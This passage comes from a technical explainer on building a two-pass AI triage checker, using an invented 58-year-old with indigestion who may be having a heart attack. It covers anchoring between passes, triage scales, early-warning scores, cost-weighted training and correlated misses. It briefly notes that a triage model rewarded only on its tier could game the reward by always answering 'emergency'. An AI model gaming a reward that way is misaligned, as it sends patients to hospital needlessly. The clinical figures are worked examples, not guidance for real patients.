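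This design has a weakness for triage because the run that wrote the questions could read the draft, even though the runs that answered them could not. Asking where each listed person was born can expose a wrong name, but it can't reveal a name that the draft left out. Similarly, if the first pass has settled on reflux and writes the checking questions, it may ask whether an antacid helps and whether the pain follows meals. A separate run could answer both questions correctly, but neither asks about the heart.

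### How a summary carries the conclusion

A developer may prefer to pass on a summary because transcripts are long and the second pass costs less with a shorter input. Suppose the first pass has concluded that the invented patient probably has reflux, and then writes this:

> 58-year-old with diabetes. Indigestion since a heavy meal, with similar episodes before. Takes metformin. No alarm symptoms reported.

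The summary doesn't mention reflux or any other diagnosis, so a filter that removes diagnoses would let it through. Yet almost everything in it fits reflux. The first pass included the meal and the earlier episodes because they supported its explanation, and left out the sweating because it had attributed that to discomfort. The last sentence is worse than this omission, because a reader will take "no alarm symptoms reported" to mean that the patient doesn't have any, when nobody asked about chest pain or breathlessness.

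Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patient's chance of a heart attack is 0.8% before we account for the sweating, and that sweating is five times as common in patients like this who are having a heart attack as in those who aren't. The initial odds are 0.008/0.992, or about 0.0081. Multiplying by five gives 0.040, a probability of about 4%. With the threshold of roughly 1% from the earlier example, the full transcript justifies sending the patient to hospital, but the summary doesn't because it omits the sweating. A second pass that answers "routine" has reasoned correctly from the summary, so a better prompt or model would not help.

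In general, the summary s depends on the first pass's output, r and d, as well as on the case x. The second pass cannot recover any fact about x that s omits. If a separate run wrote the summary without reading the differential, the first pass's conclusion would not influence it, but that run could still omit the sweating as a minor detail. It is safer to copy the patient's own words in full and take measurements directly from the device or form that recorded them.

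Even a raw transcript can reveal the first pass's opinion if the same model also conducted the interview. Its questions about antacids and spicy food show what it was considering, and a remark such as "that sounds like reflux" reveals the diagnosis. The program can remove such remarks, but it has to keep enough of each question to make sense of a patient's "no". The case may also arrive with the label "digestive complaint", or with articles about reflux that the first pass looked up. The developer has to inspect the exact text that reaches the second pass to find these leaks.

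Giving the second pass the raw case removes this channel but doesn't ensure that the model uses every fact in the case. The models that Srirag and colleagues tested had the whole conversation and still relied on the opening complaint.

### What an earlier opinion does to the next one

Two medical studies have compared models' answers with and without someone else's opinion in the context. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model first read the case alone and gave its differential and next steps. It then read the case with a clinician's reasoning and was told to do its own analysis. The clinician's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in one version and omitted it in a misleading version.

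With the misleading list, models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, but the drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points. GPT-5's fell by 10.4 points without extended reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro's rate barely fell. Newer models with more reasoning seem less swayed by a wrong opinion, though the Claude models showed no clear trend with reasoning length.

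The results for next steps are more relevant to urgency. The misleading clinician also recommended actions that could delay the right tests or harm the patient, and independent clinicians rated how serious the harm could be. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the recommendations rated potentially fatal. GPT-5 at high reasoning, which had barely lost any diagnostic accuracy, still repeated 25.9% of them. A model can apparently keep the right diagnosis on its list and still adopt someone else's bad plan. A second pass that reads "reflux, try an antacid, routine appointment" might adopt that plan too.

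The other study, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), varied whether the physician or the AI answered first. Seventy physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some consulted the AI from the start, and others wrote down their own answers before giving them to the AI along with the case. The researchers examined 58 cases, half from each group. When the AI had received the physician's three diagnoses first, its own list contained all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had answered first. The physician's input sometimes influenced the AI even when the AI had been instructed to disregard it.

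Leaving the differential out of the second pass's context is more reliable than asking the model to disregard it. If the prompt says "ignore the differential above and judge the urgency independently", the differential is still in the context, and the model may follow the differential anyway.

None of these studies compared blinded and unblinded urgency passes on the same cases. Lopez and Everett measured diagnoses and next steps, and the opinions in their studies came from people, not another model run. Cortico Health Technologies ran the experiment closest to urgency, and adding a clinician's benign working diagnosis did not significantly change any model's results. So there is good evidence that an earlier opinion can steer a model's answer, but no direct evidence that hiding that opinion reduces missed emergencies.

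### The case for showing the differential

The study by Lopez and colleagues also contains the best argument against blinding. When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, all 21 configurations did better, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. This is almost four times the average loss from the misleading list. If q is the share of cases in which the earlier opinion misleads, the average change from showing it is

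20.4 × (1 − q) − 5.4 × q

which stays positive until q reaches 20.4/25.8, or about 79%. Taken at face value, the differential would have to mislead in roughly four cases out of five before hiding it paid off.

Applying this to a second pass raises several problems. The expert list contained the answer by design, so a model could score by copying it, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge. The experts also knew things the models didn't, whereas a first pass by the same model adds little that the second pass doesn't already have. Finally, the sum gives gains and losses equal weight, but designers add a second pass mainly for cases the first pass gets wrong, where misleading differentials are much more common than usual.

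Still, blinding does lose something in one situation. Suppose the first pass lists a heart attack near the bottom of the invented patient's differential but assigns "routine" anyway. The blinded second pass reads the transcript, gives too little weight to the sweating and also assigns "routine". The two passes have made different mistakes, but the patient still stays at home. If the second pass had seen "heart attack" in the differential, it might have reread the transcript, given the sweating more weight and sent the patient to hospital.

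A designer could try to keep this benefit by showing the second pass an unranked list of only the dangerous diagnoses, without probabilities. That would remove the impression that reflux is the most likely diagnosis. But the second pass could treat any diagnosis missing from the list as ruled out, so if the first pass omitted heart attack, the list might make the second pass less likely to consider it.

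### Commit first, then reveal

The usual compromise is to hide the differential until the second pass has given its answer, and only then show it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Isolate the inputs. The program collects the patient's messages, age, medicines and measurements. It leaves out the first pass's reasoning, differential, tier and summary, and any opinion it gave the patient.
2. Commit to a tier. The second pass returns one tier, with the facts from the case that support it.
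3. Record the tier. The program stores it together with the exact input and the time, where neither pass can change it.
4. Reveal the differential. The program now shows it to the second pass and asks whether anything in the case calls for a different tier.
5. Log any change. The program stores the new tier next to the old one, with the reason for the change.

For the invented patient, the second pass might first assign "routine" because it missed the sweating. After the reveal points it to a possible heart attack, it finds the sweating in the transcript and changes the tier to "emergency". In the opposite case, it first assigns "emergency", then changes to "routine" after reading that reflux is the leading diagnosis. This second change is based only on the first pass's judgment, not on any new fact about the patient. To distinguish the two cases, the program can require the second pass to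 support any change by quoting the patient's words or a measurement, and check that the quotation appears in the case.

The first tier is worth recording even if the second pass may change it, because a stored tier with its exact input shows whether the check was independent. Hospital double checks illustrate the problem. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain high-risk medicines before giving them. The systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second nurse confirms what the first has already found. If one nurse says "five units, right?" and the other agrees, only one has worked out the dose, but the form has two signatures, just as it would after an independent check.

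Evidence from human double-checking doesn't settle how much independence helps. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double checks lead to fewer medication errors than single checks. Most of the studies in that review had not defined independent checking or measured whether nurses did it, so their results can't easily distinguish an ineffective procedure from a useful one that nurses often skipped. Nurses' reasons for skipping it include interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. Software avoids most of these problems because a program can withhold the differential until it has stored an urgency tier.

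Everett and colleagues tested something close to commit-then-reveal with people. Physicians in one group wrote down their own answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them. After revision, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. However, the AI alone scored higher than physicians using conventional resources, so its opinion was usually worth having, whereas a differential from another run of the same model has no such advantage.

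The trial also gives a reason to doubt the value of committing to an answer first. Physicians who consulted the AI from the start scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who wrote their own answers first. Overall scores, at 85% and 82%, did not differ significantly, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of that size. The researchers call the study exploratory, but the result goes against the expectation that seeing an opinion early does more harm than seeing it late.

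For models, the main risk of the reveal is that the second pass abandons a correct tier, and the wording can affect that risk. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven models with arguments against their answers, either unattributed or labeled as the model's own output from an earlier session. All seven changed their answers more often when the argument was labeled as their own, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that such labels also shift the ratings models give to written work, up or down depending on which quality they are rating. Neither experiment concerned triage, but both suggest that the program should present the differential without naming its author.

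It may help to tell the second pass that the differential is uncertain. Lopez and colleagues tested prompts that described the clinician as unsure, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With these prompts, the models regained the accuracy they had lost to the misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of the expert reasoning. The differential could likewise be revealed to the second pass as an unverified draft that may be missing something. This change is easy to make, but it may not work as well for urgency as for diagnosis.

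The opposite risk is that the second pass keeps its first tier when it should revise it. After step 2, that tier is part of the model's own conversation, which is where Tsui found models least likely to correct an error. Lopez and colleagues found that some models readily changed their answers when a clinician disagreed, while others hardly changed theirs. With a model of the second kind, the reveal adds a call without changing the tier. The designer could instead give the case, the recorded tier and the differential to a third run that has not yet given an answer, but that run would see both earlier opinions.

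The program could also let the reveal raise the tier but never lower it. The reveal could then no longer make the second pass downgrade an emergency, but false alarms would stand even when the differential contained a good reason to withdraw them. Once the patients' outcomes are known, the developer can use the log to choose between these rules. Among patients who had an emergency, the developer can count how often the reveal raised a tier that was too low and how often it lowered one that was right. If the second number is larger, the second pass would do better without the reveal.

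## How the second pass decides the tier

A blinded second pass receives the patient's words and perhaps some measurements, but nothing from the first pass. To assign a tier from this information, it can follow a hospital triage scale, list the dangerous conditions that the information doesn't rule out, apply fixed rules that clinicians wrote in advance, or use a classifier, a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones.

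To compare the four on the 58-year-old with indigestion, suppose the patient uses the chat tool at a pharmacy kiosk that takes measurements. The kiosk records a heart rate of 96, 18 breaths a minute, an oxygen saturation of 96%, a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) of 118 and a temperature of 36.4°C. The patient is alert. None of these values is alarming, but they don't rule out a heart attack.

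### Following a triage scale

In the second pass, the model receives the transcript, the measurements and the rules of a scale such as ESI, works through the decision points and returns a level. Errors typically occur at point B, which needs the most medical judgement. For the invented patient, a model that connects the sweating with the patient's age and diabetes stops there and returns level 2. A model that accepts "indigestion" but still expects an ECG and blood tests returns level 3, because none of the kiosk's measurements is dangerous enough to raise the patient to level 2.

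Level 3 also means something different outside a hospital. In an emergency department, a level 3 patient waits near nurses who can reassess them. The developer of a chat tool has to decide whether level 3 becomes "emergency" or "same day", and that decision matters as much for the patient as the model's answer.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 39,375 records from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, where 25 emergency physicians had assigned ESI levels as patients arrived. A single prompt asked seven models for the ESI level, the right specialty and whether to admit the patient. Agreement with the physicians, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was highest for DeepSeek v3.1 (0.467) and Gemini 2.5 (0.465). Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.402, and the other four scored between 0.176 and 0.304. The abstract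 also gives Claude Sonnet 4 a kappa of about 0.467, but the results table and a direct comparison of the models both put it lower.

On average, every model chose a more urgent level than the physicians, by between 0.15 and 0.74 of a level. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this average. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average difference but the worst agreement.

Claude Sonnet 4's specialty referrals suggest that it could usually tell which part of the body was affected but not how ill the patient was. It did well at identifying eye patients and children, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.85, but scored 0.19 for the shock room, which takes the sickest patients, and 0.24 for the fast track, which takes the mildest cases. Nedos and colleagues think missing vital signs held the models back, but they report that the gaps were mainly in mild cases, which would do little to explain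 the shock room result.

The physicians' levels are also opinions. The study did not follow patients up, so it can't show who was right when a model chose a more urgent level. All seven models now have successors, but these may still give unusable answers, as DeepSeek did 9.6% of the time, for example by naming a clinic that did not exist. A second pass needs a default tier for such cases, and urgent is safer than routine.

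These models applied the scale from memory. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) instead gave DeepSeek-V3 relevant text. Their system summarises the triage nurse's note, selects up to two sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and finds similar patients among 3,000 past cases. The model forms one provisional category from the general definitions, one from the guidelines and one from the past cases, and then reconciles them. They tested the system on 236 real patients. Senior nurses had set the correct categories without seeing the originally assigned ones. Kappa was 0.801 without the retrieved text and 0.902 with it, and exact agreement rose from 54.2% to 80.2%.

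Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. When the researchers grouped the five categories into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, over-triage fell from 28.8% to 12.7%, while under-triage went from four patients to three. The plain model rated all 46 immediate patients correctly but rated four urgent patients non-urgent. With retrieval, the three under-triaged patients were all immediate patients rated urgent. Three patients are too few to establish a difference (p = 0.25), but fewer false alarms may not justify under-rating immediate patients in a second pass meant to catch emergencies.

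A plain DeepSeek model scored 0.801 in Hong Kong, while a closely related model scored 0.467 in Thessaloniki. Differences between the tests probably explain more of this gap than differences between the models. Wong and Wong put the category definitions in the prompt and used a consensus of experienced nurses as the reference. They also included extra patients from the rarest categories, which tends to raise weighted kappa because the same errors lower it less when urgency varies more among patients. A kappa from one triage study is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do in another.

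Retrieval can also bring anchoring back by letting an early guess about the illness influence the answer, even when no first pass has influenced it. To find past cases, the system predicts one or two specialties likely to treat the patient and then searches only within them. If it predicts surgery for the invented patient, because discomfort after a meal suggests gallstones, the search will return patients with gallstones and none with heart attacks.

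### Listing what the facts do not rule out

The prompt can leave the scale aside and ask which dangerous conditions remain possible. The pass then works in four steps:

1. List the conditions that could explain the complaint and would do serious harm if the patient waited.
2. For each one, quote the facts in the case that make it more or less likely.
3. Remove a condition only if the facts make it too unlikely to act on.
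4. Return the most urgent tier that any remaining condition requires.

For the invented patient, a heart attack stays on the list because of the age, the diabetes and the sweating. The heavy meal and the earlier episodes fit reflux, but they don't make a heart attack unlikely enough to ignore. A perforated ulcer is less likely without severe pain. A tear in the aorta usually causes sudden pain, and nobody has asked how the discomfort began. The answer is "emergency", whether or not reflux is the most likely diagnosis.

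The typical failure is too many false alarms. Ruling out a heart attack takes an ECG and blood tests, so a model that takes "rule out" literally will send everyone with indigestion to hospital. Step 3 therefore has to apply the cost threshold to the combined probability of the conditions the model proposes to remove, which works only if the model's probabilities are reasonable.

A second weakness is in step 1, where the model writes its own short differential. If it tends to omit heart attack when the symptoms resemble indigestion, heart attack won't be on the list. Clinicians can reduce this risk by writing a checklist for each common complaint. Step 4 can fail too, as in the earlier case where a model named ketoacidosis and still advised waiting a day or two. A program could carry out that last step by looking up a minimum tier for each remaining condition. The model could still raise the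 tier, for example when black stools make anaemia more dangerous than usual.

This method also produces the next question to ask, which matters because some tools skip the questions. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon Health AI, tested ten models as assistants that could book appointments, handle prescriptions and arrange video consultations. Each model talked to simulated patients in the same 1,200 scenarios, and a panel of language models graded the conversations on six dimensions. Pass rates varied most on triage, from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. The assistants often carried out administrative requests without checking the patient's symptoms.

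If the 58-year-old only asks for an appointment about indigestion, such an assistant could book it correctly and never learn about the sweating. This is less likely with a more capable model, since those did better at triage in the benchmark. The grades are approximate, because the panel and the clinicians who checked it scored within one point of each other on a five-point scale in 79% to 93% of comparisons.

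A separate urgency pass that runs on every conversation would at least consider urgency, no matter what the patient asked for. It should also be able to report that it has too little information and give the question that would help most.

### Fixed rules and early-warning scores

A fixed safety rule always gives the same output for the same input, and no wording in a model's reasoning can talk it out of that output. The best-known rules for vital signs are early-warning scores. Hospitals in the United Kingdom use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. It gives points for seven measurements, and the further a value is from normal, the more points it scores. The invented patient's score is:

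| Measurement | Patient's value | Scores 0 if | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% | 96% or more | 0 |
| Extra oxygen | none | none | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 111 to 219 | 0 |
| Heart rate | 96 | 51 to 90 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 36.4°C | 36.1 to 38.0°C | 0 |
| Total | | | 1 |

A patient needs an urgent review if the total is 5 or 6 or if any single measurement scores 3, and an emergency response if the total is 7 or more. This patient's total of 1 is in the lowest band above zero.

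Suppose the patient is having a heart attack and gets worse. Breathing rises to 22 (2 points), oxygen saturation falls to 94% (1), blood pressure drops to 104 (1), heart rate reaches 112 (2) and temperature is 36.0°C (1). The total is now 7, but the patient has lost the time it took to rise. NEWS2 measures how far the body has already moved from normal and ignores the sweating and the diabetes. A high score is therefore a good reason to raise the tier, but the second pass shouldn't lower it just because the score is low. Most people using a chat tool at home can't provide all seven measurements, and a program should never score a missing value as normal.

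Rules can also cover symptoms and drugs. For the invented patient, a useful rule would send anyone over 50 with diabetes, upper abdominal discomfort and sweating to hospital. Such rules typically fail because of wording. If the program searches for "sweat", it misses a patient who "came over all clammy" and flags one who reports "no sweating". A language model could extract the symptoms first and leave the decision to the rule. The model could still extract a symptom incorrectly, but it couldn't classify the combination as harmless.

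*Complete escape register catalog* (Siegel, 2026), an error log from a medication-review system, illustrates what a fixed rule adds. It records the failures of PharmMesh, a pipeline in which six language-model agents prepare a care plan for a pharmacist. The log supplements a preprint on Research Square, where researchers post papers before peer review, and all the patients in it are synthetic.

One of them is an 82-year-old man who takes digoxin, a heart drug whose toxic dose is close to its useful one. He has nausea, yellow-tinted vision, confusion and a slow heart rate. His digoxin level is 2.1 nanograms per millilitre, above the toxic limit of 2.0, and his potassium is low, which makes digoxin more dangerous. In the original design, urgency depended entirely on one agent's verdict on the care plan. The agent agreed with the plan in 6 of 16 runs, and agreement produced a low urgency rating.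 This rating appears in the log as yellow, for routine review, in one place and as green in another.

The reviewing agent was judging whether the plan was sound, but a patient with a sound plan can still need immediate help. Siegel describes another case in which better reasoning made the problem worse. The plan for a high-risk patient improved so much that the reviewer stopped objecting, and the rating fell to green. This is a strong reason to have the second pass judge the patient instead of the first pass's work.

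Siegel's solution was a coded rule that takes its facts directly from the patient's record. If the patient takes digoxin, has a level of at least 2.0 and has a symptom of toxicity, the rating is red whatever the agents conclude. With this rule, the digoxin patient was rated red in every run, including those in which the reviewer agreed with the plan. However, Siegel tested the rule on the case that had prompted it, one of only four test patients, so the result is little evidence of how the rule would work on other patients.

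The log also contains several examples of how fixed rules go wrong:

- One table adds a third condition for a red rating, a drug that interacts with digoxin, but the pseudocode leaves it out. A poisoned patient without an interacting drug would be red under one version and yellow under the other.
- A patient with the same symptoms and a level of 1.9 would get only yellow, although Siegel notes that toxicity can occur below the limit when potassium is low.
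- The digoxin level was 26 days old when the pipeline ran, and the pseudocode doesn't check the date.
- The drug rules cover only digoxin and warfarin, a blood thinner.

In another case, the fixed rules alone would have rated a patient green. The reviewing agent objected because the laboratory results were 24 days old and a dose increase was pending, and the rating became red. No rule covered this risk. Fixed rules work best for dangers that clinicians can specify exactly, where they set a minimum urgency that the model can raise but not lower.

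### Using a classifier trained on past cases

A classifier takes a fixed list of fields, such as age, diabetes, complaint and heart rate, and returns a probability. Training sets how much each field counts so that the probabilities best fit past cases. For the invented patient, the classifier might return 4%, which is high enough to send the patient to hospital. It typically fails when a relevant field is missing. Without a field for sweating, for example, it can't take sweating into account, so it would make the same mistake as a second pass that reads only the incomplete summary.

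Trained classifiers can do better than language models on measurements. *CARE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on intensive-care patients who reported no pain and were not agitated, but had low blood pressure (a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than five minutes of the past hour). The methods had to predict whether a patient's organ function would worsen markedly within 12 hours. The test set contained 500 records with this outcome and 500 without it. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing scores 50%.

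| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, single pass | 19.8% | 83.4% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, single pass | 38.0% | 60.0% | 49.0% |
| LLaDA2.1-Flash, single pass | 93.9% | 6.9% | 50.4% |
| Majority vote of the three | 42.9% | 56.0% | 49.4% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 27.5% | 74.4% | 50.9% |
| Debate, then most confident answer | 33.6% | 66.2% | 49.9% |
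| CARE (gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5) | 52.2% | 57.0% | 54.6% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 54.6% | 66.8% | 60.7% |

Only LLaDA came close to giving everyone the same answer. The other single passes, the vote, and the debates leaned towards "stable" to varying degrees. All six methods did roughly as well as guessing.

In CARE, GPT-5 writes a scale of risk states and advises on how patients move between them, without seeing any patient's values. A local model then requests further measurements and makes the decision. This balanced the errors better but improved accuracy only slightly. With 500 records in each group, chance can shift balanced accuracy by about three percentage points in either direction. CARE scored 50.4% with Qwen as the local model and 49.5% with LLaDA. In the full pool, 8.7% of patients got worse. At that rate, a flag from the best version of CARE would raise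 a patient's probability of getting worse to only about 10%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the conflict between symptoms and vital signs, but their follow-up test makes this doubtful. On 200 records where both looked worrying, gpt-oss-120b still identified only 22% of the patients who got worse, and LLaDA still flagged most of those who did not. The task may be too hard for models that have never seen labelled examples of it.

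The comparison was not like-for-like, because the random forest learned from 400 such examples that the language models did not have, but it suggests that a few hundred labelled cases can help more than several rounds of debate. Another result suggests caution about rules written by a model. The initial risk states came from a scale that GPT-5 wrote and no clinicians checked. On its own, this step flagged 98.8% of the patients who got worse, but also 99.8% of those who did not.

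Predicting organ failure in intensive care is a different task from triage, and the 22 fields included laboratory results that a chat tool wouldn't have. A classifier trained on people who went to hospital will also probably give probabilities that are too high for people who ask a chat tool about indigestion at home.

### Nurses' labels or patients' outcomes

Classifiers, and language models trained further for triage, need a target to learn from. The easiest target to obtain is the tier that a nurse assigned. It reflects what was knowable on arrival, and hospitals have millions of examples. But a model trained on these tiers would also learn the nurses' errors, which in the Californian data include missing about a third of critically ill patients and under-triaging Black patients more often than White patients.

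Outcomes such as death, intensive care or emergency surgery don't depend on the nurse's opinion. Wong and Wong compared nurse ratings and outcomes as targets on 226 of their patients. Nurses had rated 117 of the 130 patients whose later course was serious as urgent or higher, so a model that reproduced the nurses' ratings perfectly would have missed 13. The system with retrieval missed 6. But their definition of "serious" included anyone admitted to hospital or given an intravenous drug, so some of the 13 may have been able to wait safely.

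Outcomes have their own biases. Suppose a nurse recognises a heart attack, the hospital opens the blocked artery within the hour, and the patient goes home without needing intensive care. If the target is "died or needed intensive care", this patient counts as a non-emergency. The model then learns that similar patients can wait, even though this one did well because treatment was fast. A better target would include the confirmed diagnosis of any condition that needs rapid treatment, even if the treatment worked.

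Missing outcomes are another problem. Ten of the 236 patients in Hong Kong left before anyone saw them, and Wong and Wong excluded them from this comparison. A chat tool would have many more patients whose outcomes are unknown. If it tells a patient to stay at home and the patient never contacts the same health service again, a missed heart attack can look like a correct "routine" rating in the records.

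Experts can also relabel cases using only what was known on arrival. In Hong Kong, two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience did this independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed closely (kappa 0.887). Relabeling hundreds of thousands of training cases this way would take too much time, but relabeling a test set is practical. A developer could train the model on outcomes, then use the expert labels to check whether it assigns tiers that the arrival information doesn't justify.

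### Making a miss cost more than a false alarm

During training, a loss function measures how wrong each prediction is, and the model learns to reduce it. Standard training treats a missed emergency and a false alarm as equally bad. A weighted loss makes the miss more expensive:

L = −[w × y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for an emergency and 0 otherwise, p is the model's output, and w is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the real probability of an emergency is q, the output that minimises this loss is

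p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 100, a patient with a 4% chance of a heart attack gets an output of 4/(4 + 0.96), or 81%. The output crosses 50% when q is 1/101, the threshold from the earlier example. In theory, then, weighting the loss by 100 and sending patients to hospital when the output is above 50% gives the same decisions as leaving the loss unweighted and sending them when the output is above about 1%.

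A developer who weights misses more heavily in training and also lowers the threshold counts the harm of a miss twice. An output of 1% from the weighted model corresponds to a real risk of about 1 in 10,000, so a 1% threshold would send nearly everyone to hospital. The unweighted model is usually easier to manage, because its output is still a probability and the developer can change the threshold without retraining.

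With more than two tiers, the single weight becomes a table of costs. If C(j, k) is the cost of assigning tier k to a patient who needs tier j, the best tier is the one with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of tier k = Σ P(j | x) × C(j, k), summed over every tier j

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs more than others, can use the same table. The model writes its reasoning and a tier, and the reward is the negative of the penalty in the table. If the penalty for false alarms is too small, the model can get a high reward by answering "emergency" every time. A reward that depends only on the tier also doesn't ensure that the reasoning is sound.

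The choice of costs can change which system looks best. Wong and Wong calculated a harm index in which a patient with a life-threatening course counts 5 if rated non-urgent, a patient with a less serious but still urgent course counts 2, and a false alarm counts 1. They used it to evaluate the systems, not to train them. Nobody rated a patient from the first group non-urgent, so the result depended on the other two weights:

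| | Urgent patients rated non-urgent (2 each) | False alarms (1 each) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 13 | 18 | 44 |
| Plain model | 8 | 30 | 46 |
| Model with retrieval | 6 | 19 | 31 |

With these weights, the nurses do slightly better than the plain model. If missing an urgent patient counted as more than 2.4 false alarms, the plain model would do better. A developer who sets w = 100 is making a much stronger judgement than the one built into this index, and patients and clinicians should have a say in it.

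### Checking the probabilities

All of these thresholds are reliable only if the model's probabilities are accurate. In a calibrated model, about 4 in 100 patients given a 4% risk turn out to have an emergency. A model can rank patients well without being calibrated, for example if every risk it estimates is ten times too high.

Training on an artificial mix of cases is a common cause. Liu and colleagues trained their classifiers on equal numbers of patients who did and did not get worse, while in the full pool only 8.7% did. If such a classifier is calibrated on the balanced mix, the correction is

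real odds = reported odds × π / (1 − π)

where π is the real share of patients who get worse. A reported risk of 30% has odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 0.087/0.913 gives odds of 0.041, or a real risk of about 4%. For other causes of miscalibration, a developer can fit a correction on cases that the model didn't see during training.

Low thresholds are hard to check because the events are rare. Among 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 1%, a developer would expect ten emergencies. Even if ten occurred, the real rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. Telling a 1% risk from a 1.5% risk takes several thousand patients with predicted risks near 1%, and the developer has to repeat the check when the tool moves to a new population.

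Asking a language model how confident it is may not help much. In one of Liu and colleagues' debates, each of three models stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the program took the most confident final answer. This method's balanced accuracy was 49.9%, no better than guessing.

### Keeping the first pass out of the training data

A developer with few labels might be tempted to use the first pass's tiers, which are free and available for every case. The second pass would then learn to predict what the first pass would say. In the notation used earlier, it would approach

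P(t | x) = Σ P(r, d | x) × P(t | x, r, d), summed over every reasoning r and differential d

This is the first pass's distribution of tiers, averaged over all the arguments it might have written. The second pass would never see the sentence that explains away the sweating, but it would have learned that sentence's effect on the tier, so hiding the first pass's text from it at run time would not remove the error.

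The second pass could even do worse than the first. Suppose the first pass wrongly rates 80 of 100 patients like the 58-year-old "routine" and correctly rates the other 20 "emergency". A second pass that has learned these proportions and returns the more likely tier will rate all 100 "routine". It would then appear to confirm the first pass's 80 mistakes.

The same leak can also occur indirectly. A clinician who corrects tiers after seeing the first pass's answer may leave many of its errors in place. Logs from a tool already in use contain tiers that the first pass helped set, and a model that writes synthetic training cases may build its own assumptions about what an emergency looks like into them. The developer should therefore record who or what assigned each training label and whether they had already seen the first pass's output.

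## When both passes miss the same emergency

Two passes can miss the same patients even if the developer keeps the first pass's output away from the second, both at run time and in training, because some emergencies are harder to recognise than others. Almost any model will assign an urgent tier to a patient who describes crushing chest pain, but the 58-year-old with indigestion often won't get one. Whatever made that case hard for the first pass is still in the transcript when the second pass reads it.

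### Why separate runs fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. To protect a critical system from programming mistakes, several teams wrote the same program separately, and the system used the output that most of the programs produced. This method, called N-version programming, can make a system very reliable if the programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that they generally won't, even if the teams never speak to each other.

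The argument carries over to triage. Let q(x) be the probability that a run of the model misses emergency x by assigning too low a tier. Averaged over all emergencies, one run misses a share E[q]. For any single emergency, two separate runs both miss with probability q(x) × q(x), because nothing connects them except the case itself. Averaging this over all emergencies gives

P(both miss) = E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

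The term (E[q])² is the product of the two average miss rates, which would be the joint miss rate if the passes failed independently. The variance of q measures how much difficulty differs between cases. Because variance is never negative, the real joint miss rate is at least (E[q])², and it equals (E[q])² only if every emergency is equally hard.

Suppose a run misses 80% of emergencies only 5% of the time, and the remaining 20% of emergencies 80% of the time. Then:

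- average miss rate: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 20%
- joint miss rate: 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.80² = 13%
- joint miss rate under independence: 0.20² = 4%

Both passes miss 13 of every 100 emergencies, compared with the 4 expected if their misses were independent. Four in five of the first pass's misses are hard cases, and the second pass misses most of those too. As a result, the second pass catches 35% of the emergencies that the first pass missed, far below the 80% it catches on average. That may well still be enough to justify running it.

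Adding more runs reduces missed emergencies only slowly. All three runs miss the same 10% of emergencies, and with five runs the figure is 6.6%. If the runs' errors were independent, these figures would be 0.8% and 0.03%. Taking a majority vote of three runs is less effective than acting on any single run that flags an emergency, and lowers the overall miss rate only from 20% to 18.5%. On the hard cases, the vote raises the miss rate from 80% for a single run to about 90%, because voting strengthens whichever answer the model usually gives.

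### When the passes find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model describes two runs of the same kind, such as two runs of one model with one prompt. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to programs that teams deliberately write with different methods. Each kind of program then has its own pattern of difficulty. With q₁ for the first pass and q₂ for the second,

P(both miss) = E[q₁ × q₂] = E[q₁] × E[q₂] + Cov(q₁, q₂)

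The covariance between the two passes' chances of missing a case is positive if cases that are hard for one pass tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two passes miss the same emergency less often than independent passes would. Littlewood derived the same possibility for redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

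To see how much this could matter, keep the numbers above for both passes, so that each still misses 20% of emergencies, and change only how many of their hard cases coincide:

| Share of each pass's hard cases that are also hard for the other | Both miss |
|---|---|
| All | 13.0% |
| Half | 7.4% |
| One fifth, as chance would produce | 4.0% |
| None | 1.8% |

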